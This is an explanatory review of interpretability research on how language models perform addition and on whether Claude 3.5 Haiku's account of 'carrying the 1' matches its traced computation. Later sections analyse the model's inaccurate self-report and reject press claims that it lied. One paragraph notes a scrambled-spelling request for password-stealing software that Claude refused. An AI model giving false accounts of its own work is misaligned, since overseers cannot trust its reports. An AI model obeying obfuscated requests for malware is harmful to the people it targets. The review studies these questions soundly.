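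A probe of the final layer's activity read the last digit of the column sum correctly in 98.6% of cases. Another probe estimated the carry potential, which gave the right carry in 92.1% of cases after rounding down. As in Claude, an exact digit appears alongside a continuous quantity. But the carry potential covers only the columns to the right of the current digit, which makes it closer to the longhand method than Claude's estimate of the size of the whole sum. Qwen also may not store the carry in continuous form, since a probe for the ordinary whole-number carry did better, at 96.8%.

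The researchers also shifted the final-layer activity in the direction from cases with a carry of 1 to cases with a carry of 2, and the output changed from 4 to 5. This is weak evidence about the carry, because the final layer is so close to the output that the shift might favor 5 over 4 however the model had computed the digit.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, asked whether a model represents a result such as 52 the same way no matter how it gets there. Gemma4-12B-it accepts text and images, so they could compare 17+35 in a sentence with 91−39 in a picture. All operands and results were between 0 and 99.

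For each combination of format and operation, the researchers searched for a small part of the residual stream that controls the answer. In layer 43 of 48, they found sets of 22 directions, out of 3,840 dimensions. When they copied the activity along these directions from one problem to a second, the model gave the first problem's answer in 69% to 86% of cases. The directions differed between text and images. Using one format's set on the other, with the same operation, recovered only 53.2% of the effect. Fitting a rotation and a change of scale between the two sets raised this to 91.4%. The numbers therefore have nearly the same arrangement in both formats, but with a different orientation and size.

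The study also found that Gemma has information about both digits of a two-digit answer before it writes the first, even though it writes them separately. The researchers divided the 22 directions into 9 that strongly affect the next digit and 13 that the output layer can't read directly. In one test, the 9 directions came from a problem with the answer 52 and the other 13 from one with the answer 57. The model still wrote 5 first, and in tests of this kind the second digit followed the 13 directions in 77.6% of cases. The researchers found the same split in a second model, Ministral-3-14B. Claude 3.5 Haiku needs both digits by the same point because its answer is a single token.

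Other results from this study raise doubts about how widely the wave account applies. The 11 directions most closely aligned with waves recovered about 84% of the full effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B, but only about 23% in Gemma. The comparison isn't even, because the Llama set had 16 directions and Gemma's had 22. But changing the waves directly made Llama favor a chosen answer in 52% of attempts, compared with about 5% in Gemma. Gemma's activity still contains clear circles with period 10, so a model can show waves without relying mainly on them to produce the answer.

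### What the accounts share and dispute

According to all of these accounts, models do not simply look up memorized sums. The neuron study, both wave studies and the trace of Claude also indicate that a model can get the size of a sum and its last digit from different internal signals, and that it combines them without a single step that produces the whole answer. The evidence is particularly strong because researchers, using different methods in different models, damaged one kind of information and left the other largely intact. Levy and Geva's work supports only part of this view, since it shows that digits matter separately but provides little evidence about how a model estimates size.

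Researchers disagree about the basic units of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain their disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues described addition in these models as a collection of rules. They consider the description in terms of waves only partial, since many of the rules they found are not periodic. Kantamneni and Tegmark described it as a rotating helix, and think a few waves and a line explain most of what the important neurons do. Both could be largely right, because a wave with a threshold can act as a rule. For newer models such as Gemma, however, the disagreement may reflect real differences in how the models add.

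The accounts also differ on whether the central step is general or specific to certain numbers. If a model rotates a helix, one operation handles every pair of last digits, so disturbing it should affect many sums. If it looks up pairs, disturbing the unit for 6 and 9 should mainly affect sums with those last digits. Nikankin and colleagues' experiments support specific units, since switching off the neurons for a rule did the most damage where the rule applied. But their rules cover broad groups of problems, such as all those with an even first operand, so the experiments don't show whether the model has a separate unit for each pair of digits.

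## Whether the lookup tables belong to the model or to the tracing tool

The researchers did not observe a lookup table in Claude directly. They observed one in the transcoder, the second network that imitates Claude's MLP layers. The conclusion about Claude depends on this argument:

1. The transcoder reproduces the activity of the model's MLP layers.
2. It does so by the same steps as the model.
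3. When the model adds, the transcoder's features form a lookup table.
4. Therefore, the model adds with a lookup table.

The operand plots leave little doubt that the transcoder has features such as "_6 + _9". It is less certain how completely the transcoder copies the model, and whether the two reach their results in the same way.

### How much of the activity the transcoder reproduces

The reconstruction errors of the largest transcoders, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 11.5% for 18L, are averages over all layers. Ameisen and colleagues give no separate figure for arithmetic, so the error on 36+59 could be smaller or larger.

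A stricter test is to run the full replacement model, whose errors grow from layer to layer. For 18L, it predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, counting only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two would probably agree more often on easier text.

Attribution graphs avoid this drift by including error nodes, but a trace cannot go back past an error node. Ameisen and colleagues measure the resulting gaps with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the important inputs to nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that the graph can trace back to the prompt's tokens.

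On a prompt about contacting a patent examiner, 18L's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input came from known sources at each of three steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the influence could be traced back to the start.

In the worst cases, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. The researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Claude for password-stealing software, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

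The graph for 36+59 is much clearer. Still, with an average error of about a fifth, a second mechanism, such as a carry signal, could be operating alongside the one in the diagram. The error alone isn't a reason to think the features in the diagram are wrong.

### Measurements of faithfulness

Even a perfect copy of the outputs would not settle whether the steps are the same, just as two programs can sort a list identically by different methods. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with no error at all on its training text might still have learned a different function, which would produce errors on unfamiliar inputs. They tested mechanistic faithfulness, the agreement between the steps, in several ways:

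| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a feature's influence in the graph predict how much the output changes without it? | Not named (20 prompts) | Yes, better than its activity or its direct edges do |
| Does one feature's influence on another predict how much the other changes without it? | Not named (20 prompts) | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Does a disturbance have the same effect in the original and the local replacement model one layer later? | 18L | Cosine similarity of about 0.8, normalized squared error of about 0.4 |

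A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the graph ranks the effects perfectly, and 0 would mean that its ranking is unrelated to the actual one. The result of 0.72 is fairly high, but this is partly because these experiments nearly guarantee that a feature's direct effects match the graph.

The test on 18L is the most demanding because it compares the two whole models. The researchers made the same change in both, for example by altering an early feature, and recorded how activity changed in later layers. They compared these effects using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two effects have the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. In the next layer, the similarity was about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on where and how the researchers changed the models.

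The agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activity better, did slightly worse on this test. The researchers suspect that the sizes diverge because the local replacement model holds the scaling factors fixed.

So for 18L, the graph shows connections between nearby layers more accurately than effects that build up over many layers. The paper gives no comparable figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and none of the three results is specific to addition.

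Ameisen and colleagues also describe a case in which their cross-layer transcoder may have missed part of the mechanism. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders for each layer also showed features for the city activating a feature for Denmark, and then showed the city and country features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder's graph contains no such loop. If the original model has the loop, the simpler graph is unfaithful to it.

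### A false feature for a repeated input

In a small artificial network with a known mechanism, researchers can check directly whether a transcoder finds it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of every number in a list:

*yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)*

Each number has its own two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, and no number affects the result for another. Olah trained a transcoder on lists whose entries were either 0 or random values between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned the correct mechanism, with almost exactly these two features for each number.

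Olah then made one list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), appear repeatedly in the training data. When *p* made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognized *p* as a whole and produced the whole answer. The features for the first three numbers became inactive on *p*. The original network treats *p* like any other list, so nothing in it corresponds to the additional feature.

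This feature helps the transcoder because training penalizes activity. The correct mechanism needs three active features to handle *p*, whereas the false one needs only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false feature's activity is

*max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)*

and that the feature for positive values of *x₁* has become

*max(0, x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2)*

with matching changes for *x₂* and *x₃*. On *p*, the false feature has an activity of 1 and the other three have 0, so the answer is correct. It is also correct if only one of the three numbers is positive and the other two are 0. But for the list (1, 1, 0, ...), the false feature is inactive and the other features give (0.5, 0.5, 0, ...) instead of (1, 1, 0, ...). If such lists are rare in the training data, the transcoder can have a low average error and still use the wrong mechanism.

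Olah found that false features required both a repeated input and a penalty on activity. Both conditions probably hold for Claude's transcoder, since some sums are common in ordinary text. However, the "_6 + _9" feature does not look like a memorized example, because it is active on all sums with those last digits and also in citations and tables. If it is an artifact, it must come from the recurring pair of digits rather than one repeated sum.

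A transcoder's method also can't differ too much from the model's, because, as Olah points out, the transcoder must match the real activity after every step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to use the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, because one of its features can contribute to the output of many layers at once.

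Olah tried to prevent the false feature by adding a training penalty that applies when the transcoder's output responds differently from the original's to small changes in the input. The penalty removed the false feature, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly off. Olah describes the whole study as preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues' training formula for Claude's transcoder has no such penalty.

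### A two-step calculation reduced to one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how a transcoder that can write to several layers can leave out a step of a calculation. The researchers set the weights of a network with two MLP layers by hand. The network takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each +1 or −1, and computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), which is true when *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*.

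The first layer has four neurons that compare the inputs within each pair:

*e = max(0, a − b − 1)*, *f = max(0, b − a − 1)*

*g = max(0, c − d − 1)*, *h = max(0, d − c − 1)*

The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

*i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)*

If *a* and *b* are +1 and −1, then *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. If *c* and *d* are −1 and +1, then *g* is 0 and *h* is 1. The final neuron then gives 1+1−1=1, which means yes. If *c* is +1 instead, *c* and *d* are equal, so *h* is 0 and the final neuron gives 1+0−1=0.

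The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly. But when the penalty on activity was strong enough, it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table, using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each recognized one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and supplied the results of both layers directly. The other four detected pairs with equal inputs and canceled the corresponding intermediate results.

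When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, they recovered both steps. The lookup table is correct for every possible input, but it is misleading about interventions. Removing the second-layer neuron from the real network destroys the answer, but nothing in the table shows that this neuron matters.

The transcoder's training formula favors the shortcut. Most of the penalty comes from having a feature active at all, and letting the same feature write to another layer adds relatively little. The penalty depends on the combined length of the feature's output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features would count as 2. For *N* layers, the totals are √*N* and *N*.

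If Claude's transcoder has the same bias, the trace may show fewer steps than the model takes to add. The trace for 36+59 has separate add, lookup-table and sum features, so the transcoder did not reduce everything to one step. But the lookup-table feature "_6 + _9" could still stand for several steps the model takes to combine the two digits.

### Signs of the same bias in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The researchers also looked for this bias in real language models, where the true mechanism is unknown. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the number of active features was similar in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder accounted for nearly all the influence on the answer. With separate transcoders, the influence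 accumulated steadily across layers.

The two tools also produced different explanations of one prediction. Gemma correctly predicts "sell" as the last verb in a list in the MIT License, a standard software license. With separate transcoders, the prediction came partly from features for words about selling and partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the general features, so its graph made the prediction look like pure memorization.

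Suppressing the general features made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". Suppressing them had a similar effect on a license the researchers had invented, whose wording Gemma could not have memorized. This supports the account that includes the general features, but does not prove that the cross-layer graph is wrong about how Gemma completes the real license. The researchers acknowledge that the separate transcoders might have introduced steps that Gemma doesn't use.

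Neither result comes from Anthropic's transcoder for Claude. A simple first check for the same bias would be to compare how many features are active in its early and late layers.

### How rotation could look like a lookup table

In their joint review from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe another distortion, in which a transcoder can "shatter" geometric structures in a model. Training encourages the transcoder to preserve information, but not its geometric arrangement. They give the example of a model that adds numbers by rotating a helix, where the transcoder may instead show a separate feature for each combination of inputs.

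A small calculation shows that this can happen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a model places the ten last digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and adds them by rotation. A transcoder feature could recognize the pair 6 and 9 with this formula:

*activity = max(0, cos(36° × (a − 6)) + cos(36° × (b − 9)) − 1.9)*

For 36+59, both cosines are 1, so the feature's activity is 0.1. If either last digit differs from its target, the cosines add up to at most 1.81, so the feature is inactive. When the feature is active, it can write the point for 5 to the circle that represents the sum, just as the rotation would.

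A hundred such features, one for each ordered pair of digits, would reproduce the rotation exactly. Only one would be active at a time, which suits a training procedure that penalizes activity. Each feature's operand plot would be a regular grid of points, like the one for "_6 + _9" but with the digits in only one order. The hundred output vectors would still be arranged in a circle, but an attribution graph for one sum would not show it.

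One reply to the objection is that researchers tested the features in the real model. Suppressing "_6 + _9" disrupted the last digit of 36+59, and replacing it with "_9 + _9" changed 1995 to 1998 in the citation. These experiments show that the model uses the information the features represent, but they are much weaker evidence about how it obtained that information. The same interventions would also erase the 5 and produce the 8 in a model that adds by rotation.

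Whether shattering, the approximation of a smooth shape by many separate features, makes the trace false depends on how one interprets the trace. Olah treats shattering mainly as a problem of simplicity, because it makes a model harder to understand but doesn't necessarily misrepresent its mechanism. If Claude finds the last digit by rotating a circle, the table still correctly lists which pairs of digits lead to which last digit, but it would be wrong to conclude from the table that Claude has memorized each entry separately.

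Nobody has isolated the rotation in a model, and some of Claude's features don't fit the helix. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt the lookup table, but it doesn't establish that Claude uses a rotation instead.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares transcoder features with neurons more directly. It examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the second year should be later than the first. Earlier research had found neurons that, for many starting years, lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones.

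Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and found that some of them also favor later years. Some of these affected the answer only for a narrow range of starting years. One did so only when the starting year ended in 11, and another only when it ended in 06 to 14. Goodfire notes that these features look more like lookups for special cases than the neurons did.

In the review, Lindsey and colleagues say this narrowness probably results from training for sparse activity. But Goodfire selected the features using only the prompt about 1711, and suggests that combining results from several prompts might give a cleaner picture. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that a transcoder can divide a general rule into special cases.

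### One run or a general method

The review also objects that attribution graphs are only "execution traces", or records of single runs. The graph for 36+59 would look the same whether Claude used pair detectors for all digits or only for some.

This objection is weaker for addition than for most of Anthropic's other examples, because the operand plots and virtual weights show a general pattern across many sums, though that pattern is in the transcoder.

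Lindsey and colleagues suggest automatically merging the graphs of several prompts to find general methods more directly. Another possibility is to train replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs, which would also address the shattering problem.

### Evidence from neurons

Neurons are part of the model itself, so a lookup table found in neurons could not be an artifact of a transcoder. Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons also follow rules based on exact digits and approximate ranges, which is good evidence against the idea that the whole account came from the transcoder. These rules give less support to the specific claim that Claude looks up pairs of digits.

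*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced circuits in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a transcoder, and so avoided the reconstruction error a transcoder introduces. One test question, taken from Anthropic's work on Claude, was about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found six groups of neurons that matched the groups of features in Claude, including one for Texas and one for answering "Austin". Changing the activity of five of these groups changed Llama's most likely answer. The main steps in that trace therefore do not depend on a transcoder.

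An appendix to the paper also covers addition. It describes neurons for the last digit, noisier ones for the tens digit, one that favors odd sums, and one that affects the answer when the sum is not a multiple of 5. The researchers also looked for neurons that track remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, but none did much better than chance. These results support the existence of sum features for the conditions that matter in base 10. However, the appendix lists no neurons for pairs of digits and reports no experiments that changed the activity of the addition neurons.

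The absence of pair detectors is only weak evidence against a lookup table, because the search considered only properties of the sum. Suppose a neuron contributed to the answer only when the last digits were 6 and 9, in either order. Those digits occur in 200 of the 1,000 additions whose answer ends in 5. On the paper's scale, where 0.5 is chance, the neuron would score 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The published lists include only neurons that score at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, so they would omit it.

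Llama may also have less need for pair detectors than Claude. Ameisen and colleagues attribute lookup-table features to the parallelogram constraint, which applies to both their model and its transcoder. It does not apply to Llama's gated neurons, but it would apply to an ordinary transcoder trained on Llama. Such a transcoder would need intermediate features for addition even if Llama did not, so finding them in the transcoder would not show that Llama has them.

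The shared constraint is a reason to expect an intermediate step in Claude itself, but the neuron studies provide little evidence that this step consists of pair detectors. The sum features are better supported than the lookup table.

### Replications

Several groups have reproduced the tracing method on open models. In the review, Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma 2 2B in which "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which then lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Other examples concern French antonyms, ambiguous clauses, rhymes and the comparison of years in GPT-2.

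None of these replications involved addition. Neither the review, Goodfire's study, nor the 2026 paper on neuron circuits reports repeating the 36+59 graph with a cross-layer transcoder, in an open model or a later version of Claude. The closest result comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which examined addition features in another model and found that one group of them seemed to be artifacts.

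Goodfire suggests studying how the number features of cross-layer transcoders relate to helical representations. One test would be to build a network that adds by rotation and train a cross-layer transcoder on it. If that transcoder learned features such as "_6 + _9", finding them in Claude's transcoder would be poor evidence that Claude uses a lookup table. If it learned something else, the case for a table in Claude would be stronger.

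## What Claude says when asked how it added

After tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could describe the heuristics it was using. They asked it for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" The model replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), "carried the 1", and added the tens (3+5+1=9) to get 95.

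The arithmetic in the reply is correct, and a pupil who had added the numbers on paper could have given the same explanation. But the reply doesn't mention an estimate of the sum, and the published trace has no box for a carry.

### What the researchers traced in the conversation

The model might add differently in a conversation than after the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=". To check, Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for the conversation, working backward from the answer, 95. They found the same input, add, lookup-table and sum features as in the shorter prompt. The instruction to answer in one word kept the model from writing out the longhand steps first.

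The researchers describe no suppression experiments on the conversation, so there is only indirect evidence that the features play the same role there. They probably do, since the "_6 + _9" feature kept its role even in a journal citation.

This graph covers only how the model produced 95. The model wrote its explanation afterward, in separate runs through the network, and the researchers published no trace of those runs, so it is unknown which features led the model to write "carried" or whether anything from the original calculation influenced the wording.

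Parts of the explanation also require arithmetic. The model has to produce 15 after "6+9=" and 9 after "3+5+1=". It may have carried out the longhand method while writing the explanation, but only after it had already given the answer. It could also have taken the 9 from the 95 already in the conversation. Tracing how the model produced the tokens 15 and 9 might distinguish these possibilities.

### Why the model would describe carrying

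Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different learning processes. The model learned to explain addition by simulating the explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through backpropagation, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. In their view, the model can add but has no "metacognitive" insight into how it does so.

Training may explain why Claude describes a different method from the one it uses. When a training text contains "36+59=95", any weights that make 95 more likely after the equals sign reduce the error, whatever steps the network takes to get there. When a text contains a person's account of the same sum, weights that better predict the person's words reduce the error, and people often describe carrying. Neither kind of text trains the model to describe its own steps. An accurate description would be a coincidence, which could happen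 if the model used the method people describe.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. One test would be to train two small models on texts that differ only in whether people explain addition by carrying or by rounding, as in 36+60−1. If both models developed the same addition features but described different methods, that would support Lindsey and colleagues' account. Claude's later training as an assistant could also have contributed, for example by favoring clear textbook explanations.

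### The argument that the self-report is false

The exchange seems to show that Claude gave a false account of its own calculation. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Claude produced 95 through parallel pathways for the size of the sum and its last digit.
2. Its reply describes adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.
3. These are different procedures.
4. The reply is an account of how Claude produced 95.
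5. Therefore, Claude's account of how it produced 95 is false.

Some commentators take a further step and conclude that Claude has no insight into how it adds.

The wording of the reply leaves no doubt that it describes carrying. The rest of the argument is more open to question.

### Did the answer come from the parallel pathways?

The evidence for the pathways comes from a transcoder, which may not follow the same steps as the model. But even if some details of the trace are wrong, Claude's reply misdescribes the calculation if Claude found the tens digit without first adding the ones and carrying. This is true whether the model used lookup tables, a rotating helix or a collection of simple rules.

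The suppression experiments support this weaker claim, because the tens digit stayed at 9 even when the last digit changed. There is also some support from outside the transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found neurons for the last digit of the sum in a Llama model, using sums phrased as instructions rather than as bare "calc:" prompts.

If the researchers missed a carry signal, that would be a more serious problem. *Addition in Four Movements* shows that another language model contains information about carries. Probes trained to detect a carry in the ones, tens or hundreds column of three-digit sums became steadily more accurate from around layer 14, and were close to 100% accurate for all three columns by layer 19.

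Probes for the sum also reached nearly 100% accuracy around layer 19, so the carry did not become readable noticeably earlier than the sum. This comparison can't show whether the model represented the carry before the tens digit, because the sum probes only had to distinguish between neighboring results, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. The carry information could still be a by-product, since it follows from the operands and the sum.

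It is likely that Claude did not add column by column, but a direct test for a carry is still missing.

### How different are the two procedures?

The reply matches the trace in some places. The table compares them step by step:

| Step in the reply | Closest counterpart in the trace |
|---|---|
| Add 6 and 9 | "_6 + _9" |
| Get 15 | "sum = _5", which represents only the final 5 |
| Carry the 1 | None found |
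| Add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 | None found; the size features concern the whole sum |
| Get 95 | "sum = _95" |

The model did combine 6 and 9, as its reply stated. One could also argue that the estimate of the sum has the same effect as the carry, because it selects 95 over 85. On this view, "carried the 1" loosely describes whatever made the tens digit 9 instead of 8.

This reading is too loose, because carrying makes the tens digit depend on the ones column, while the trace shows the model estimating the size of the sum separately from the last digit.

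The match on 6 and 9 is also poor evidence that the model was reporting on its own activity. Almost any explanation of 36+59 would mention these digits, because the last digit of the sum depends on them. A model that repeated a textbook explanation would get this part right too. The reply is partly accurate, but it is wrong about the carry and leaves out the estimate.

### Is the reply an account of what happened?

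A teacher who asks a pupil "how did you get that?" may want to know what went on in the pupil's head, or may want the pupil to show that the answer is correct. Claude's reply is a good justification because anyone can check each step, and the steps prove that the sum is 95. A description of the traced method, such as "the sum is near 92 and ends in 5", would convince only someone who already trusted the estimate. The word "briefly" may have made a standard justification even more likely.

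However, the reply is in the first person and the past tense. "I added the ones" and "carried the 1" are statements about past events, which a pure justification wouldn't need to include. Such statements can be false whatever the model meant by them.

The grammar isn't decisive either, because people also use such sentences to justify an answer. Someone who used a calculator might still explain the sum by the longhand method when helping a child with homework. The training text probably contains many such explanations and rarely indicates whether the writer followed the steps.

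The researchers could have removed the ambiguity by asking whether the model had added the columns one at a time before it wrote 95, or by asking it to describe its internal process rather than a method a person could check. They published no such follow-up. The reply reads most naturally as an account of what happened, and read that way, it is probably false.

### From a false report to a lack of insight

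Even a false reply would not show that the model has no insight into how it adds, because the published evidence is one exchange about one sum with one model. Lindsey and colleagues do not report how often the model gives this reply, or what it says when the question is worded differently. They call the exchange a simple instance of a capability without insight, rather than a measurement of what the model can report.

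A model could also have some information about its method and still give the textbook explanation, because that explanation is much more common in its training text. Similarly, someone who adds 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 might describe carrying if they think the listener expects it.

As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out, attention lets a transformer retrieve internal representations from earlier in a text, as long as an earlier layer computed them. While writing its explanation, Claude could therefore have drawn on some of the activity that had produced 95, but this doesn't show that it did.

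The best reply to these objections is that if nothing in training rewards a model for describing its own steps accurately, there is little reason to assume that it can. A model without insight into its method would be expected to give the textbook explanation, as Claude does, so anyone who thinks Claude has this insight needs other evidence. This is a good reason not to credit Claude with insight into how it adds, but a weaker reason to conclude that it could not report anything about its method, however the question was phrased.

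A direct test would change the calculation and check whether the explanation changes with it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a later Anthropic study, requires that a description causally depend on the internal state it describes, a criterion it calls grounding. The study also requires that this influence be internal, so that the model isn't just drawing conclusions from its own earlier output.

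To test whether Claude's explanation of 36+59 depends on its calculation, the researchers would have to change the features that led to 95 while keeping 95 in the text. If the explanation stayed the same under many such changes, it would probably not depend on the calculation. Suppressing "_6 + _9" alone would not be enough, because the model might then give a wrong sum, and its explanation might change only because a different number was in the conversation.

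A model's description of its own method can also be accurate without being grounded. Suppose another model did add by carrying, but gave the same reply as Claude because it had learned the same textbook explanation. Its reply would be accurate but show no more insight than Claude's. The study gives a similar example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer only because it was trained to.

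### A false report, a report without access, or a lie

Three criticisms of Claude's reply are easily confused. The mildest is that the reply is false, which can be judged just by comparing it with how Claude did the addition. The evidence that it is false is good, provided that the reply is an account of that calculation and the trace hasn't missed a carry.

Another criticism is that Claude had no access to the process it was describing, so information about how it had added played no part in its reply. This is probably the best guess, and it fits Lindsey and colleagues' explanation, but it is unconfirmed because the researchers did not trace how Claude produced the reply. It is also doubtful that the same claim holds for all self-reports, since Anthropic's later paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents evidence that newer Claude models can report a small part of their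 internal activity.

Nobody has published evidence that Claude lied when it described carrying. Such evidence would have to show that Claude represented its real method in a form it could report, and that it described carrying in order to hide that method. A model that had only learned to imitate human explanations would give the same reply without trying to deceive.

If Claude had no information about how it had added, it could not have been hiding its real method when it described another one, which would also count against the claim that it lied.

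### Comparison with people

People also give confident but wrong accounts of their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes. Participants were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced their response, or unaware of its influence. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by relying on ideas about plausible causes rather than by observing the process. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues suggest about Claude. Psychologists have disputed how far the conclusion extends. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the debate between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of the polarized positions on introspection.

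For mental arithmetic, how Claude compares with people depends on which part of the process a person reports. *The habituation of higher-order conscious processes* (Elsabbagh, Wright-Wilson et al., 2023) describes a recurring idea in psychology that people are conscious only of the outputs of mental operations, not the operations themselves. An adult who knows that 6+9=15 may have no idea how the 15 came to mind. But someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying has to keep the 1 in mind for a moment, so the carry is an output that the person can notice and report. Claude's reply is wrong about this kind of step. Human errors about hidden influences therefore show that false reports are not unusual, but they don't show that an adult would make the same mistake about carrying.

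### How press accounts overstated the result

The exchange shows that a model's explanation is not enough to establish how it reached an answer. Several popular accounts went beyond this evidence. *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work* says the research helps explain why language models are terrible at basic mathematics, but the example can't explain such failures, since Claude got 36+59 right. The article also concludes from the exchange that developers can't rely on model outputs when designing guardrails.

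TechSpot wrote that the bot "wouldn't even admit to using" its method and was "concealing" its actual reasoning, which suggests that Claude lied. ByteByteGo's later *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* doesn't suggest a lie, but it states that "there was no carrying" and that Claude "had no idea how it was done". The researchers did not test directly for a carry or trace how Claude produced its explanation.

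In a video called *New Research Reveals How AI “Thinks” (It Doesn’t)*, the physicist and video maker Sabine Hossenfelder presents the paper as evidence that current AI can't understand its own "thought processes" and so is nowhere near conscious. This extends one exchange with one model to AI in general. In passages quoted in a blog post, *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), Hossenfelder describes Claude's method as "free-associating numbers", but one of its pathways determines the last digit exactly. She also calls the reply "completely disconnected" from what the model did, although both involve combining 6 and 9.

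The post agrees that Claude doesn't know how it added, but rejects drawing a conclusion about consciousness from this. It cites an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, who asked children to crawl about 10 meters and then describe how they had done it. Four-year-olds generally said they had moved both arms and then both legs, or the reverse, when they had actually moved one arm and then the opposite leg, alternating. Children could describe the movement correctly only from about age seven.

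The younger children in Piaget's experiment were conscious and could crawl well, so a wrong account of one's own procedure doesn't show a lack of consciousness. In one respect, the experiment is closer to Claude's reply than the studies of hidden influences are, because the children misdescribed the order of steps in something they had just done. But this similarity doesn't show that Claude is conscious or that it will learn to describe its own method, as the older children did.

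## Later tests of models' reports about their own computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply about carrying the 1 is a single case. Other studies give better evidence of how often models misdescribe what they did, because they compare many reports with something measurable, such as a model's internal activity or its decisions on similar questions. Most of these studies test reports of things that are probably easier to describe than the steps of an addition.

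The timing of a model's account also matters. Claude answered 95 before it explained anything, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. If a model instead writes its steps first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, writing "6+9=15, carry the 1" could help it produce 95. But the written steps may not affect the answer, so only an experiment can show whether they helped.

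### Steps written before the answer

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues gave models short chains of equations, such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out the steps, which for this problem are B=5, A=1+5 and A=6. All values were single digits, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

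To test whether a model already has the answer when it starts writing, the researchers trained a probe for every token position and layer to read each variable's value from the model's activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the written steps got A right in only 17.9% of cases, compared with at least 97% for the best probe during the steps. For B, which takes one addition instead of two, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 100%. The pattern for A was similar in all nine models tested, with accuracy of at most 26% before the steps.

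Kudo and colleagues then copied activity from a problem with a different answer into the model's run. The model often switched to the other problem's answer when they copied the activity into the written steps, but copying it into the question had little effect. Even the intermediate result B=5 depended mostly on the "B=2+3" that Qwen had just written out again rather than on the same equation in the question.

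The written steps were therefore part of the computation, but they may not describe all of it. The study did not examine how the models got from 2+3 to 5. They could have used a lookup table, a rotation or something else. Kudo and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold for problems too simple to need written steps. Claude can answer 36+59 without written steps, so if it wrote out the longhand method before answering, it might already have 95 available internally.

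*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tests whether the carries a model writes down affect its later predictions, using sums of numbers with 2, 4 or 6 digits. It compares three versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of its training as an assistant. One experiment blocked the model's attention to chosen statements in its own written steps. Blocking statements that applied a carry changed later predictions more in the two later versions than in the earliest one. In the last version, blocking these statements also had a larger effect than blocking randomly chosen ones. So "carry the 1" can affect an answer when a model writes it beforehand, although the study could not reliably control the carry inside the network.

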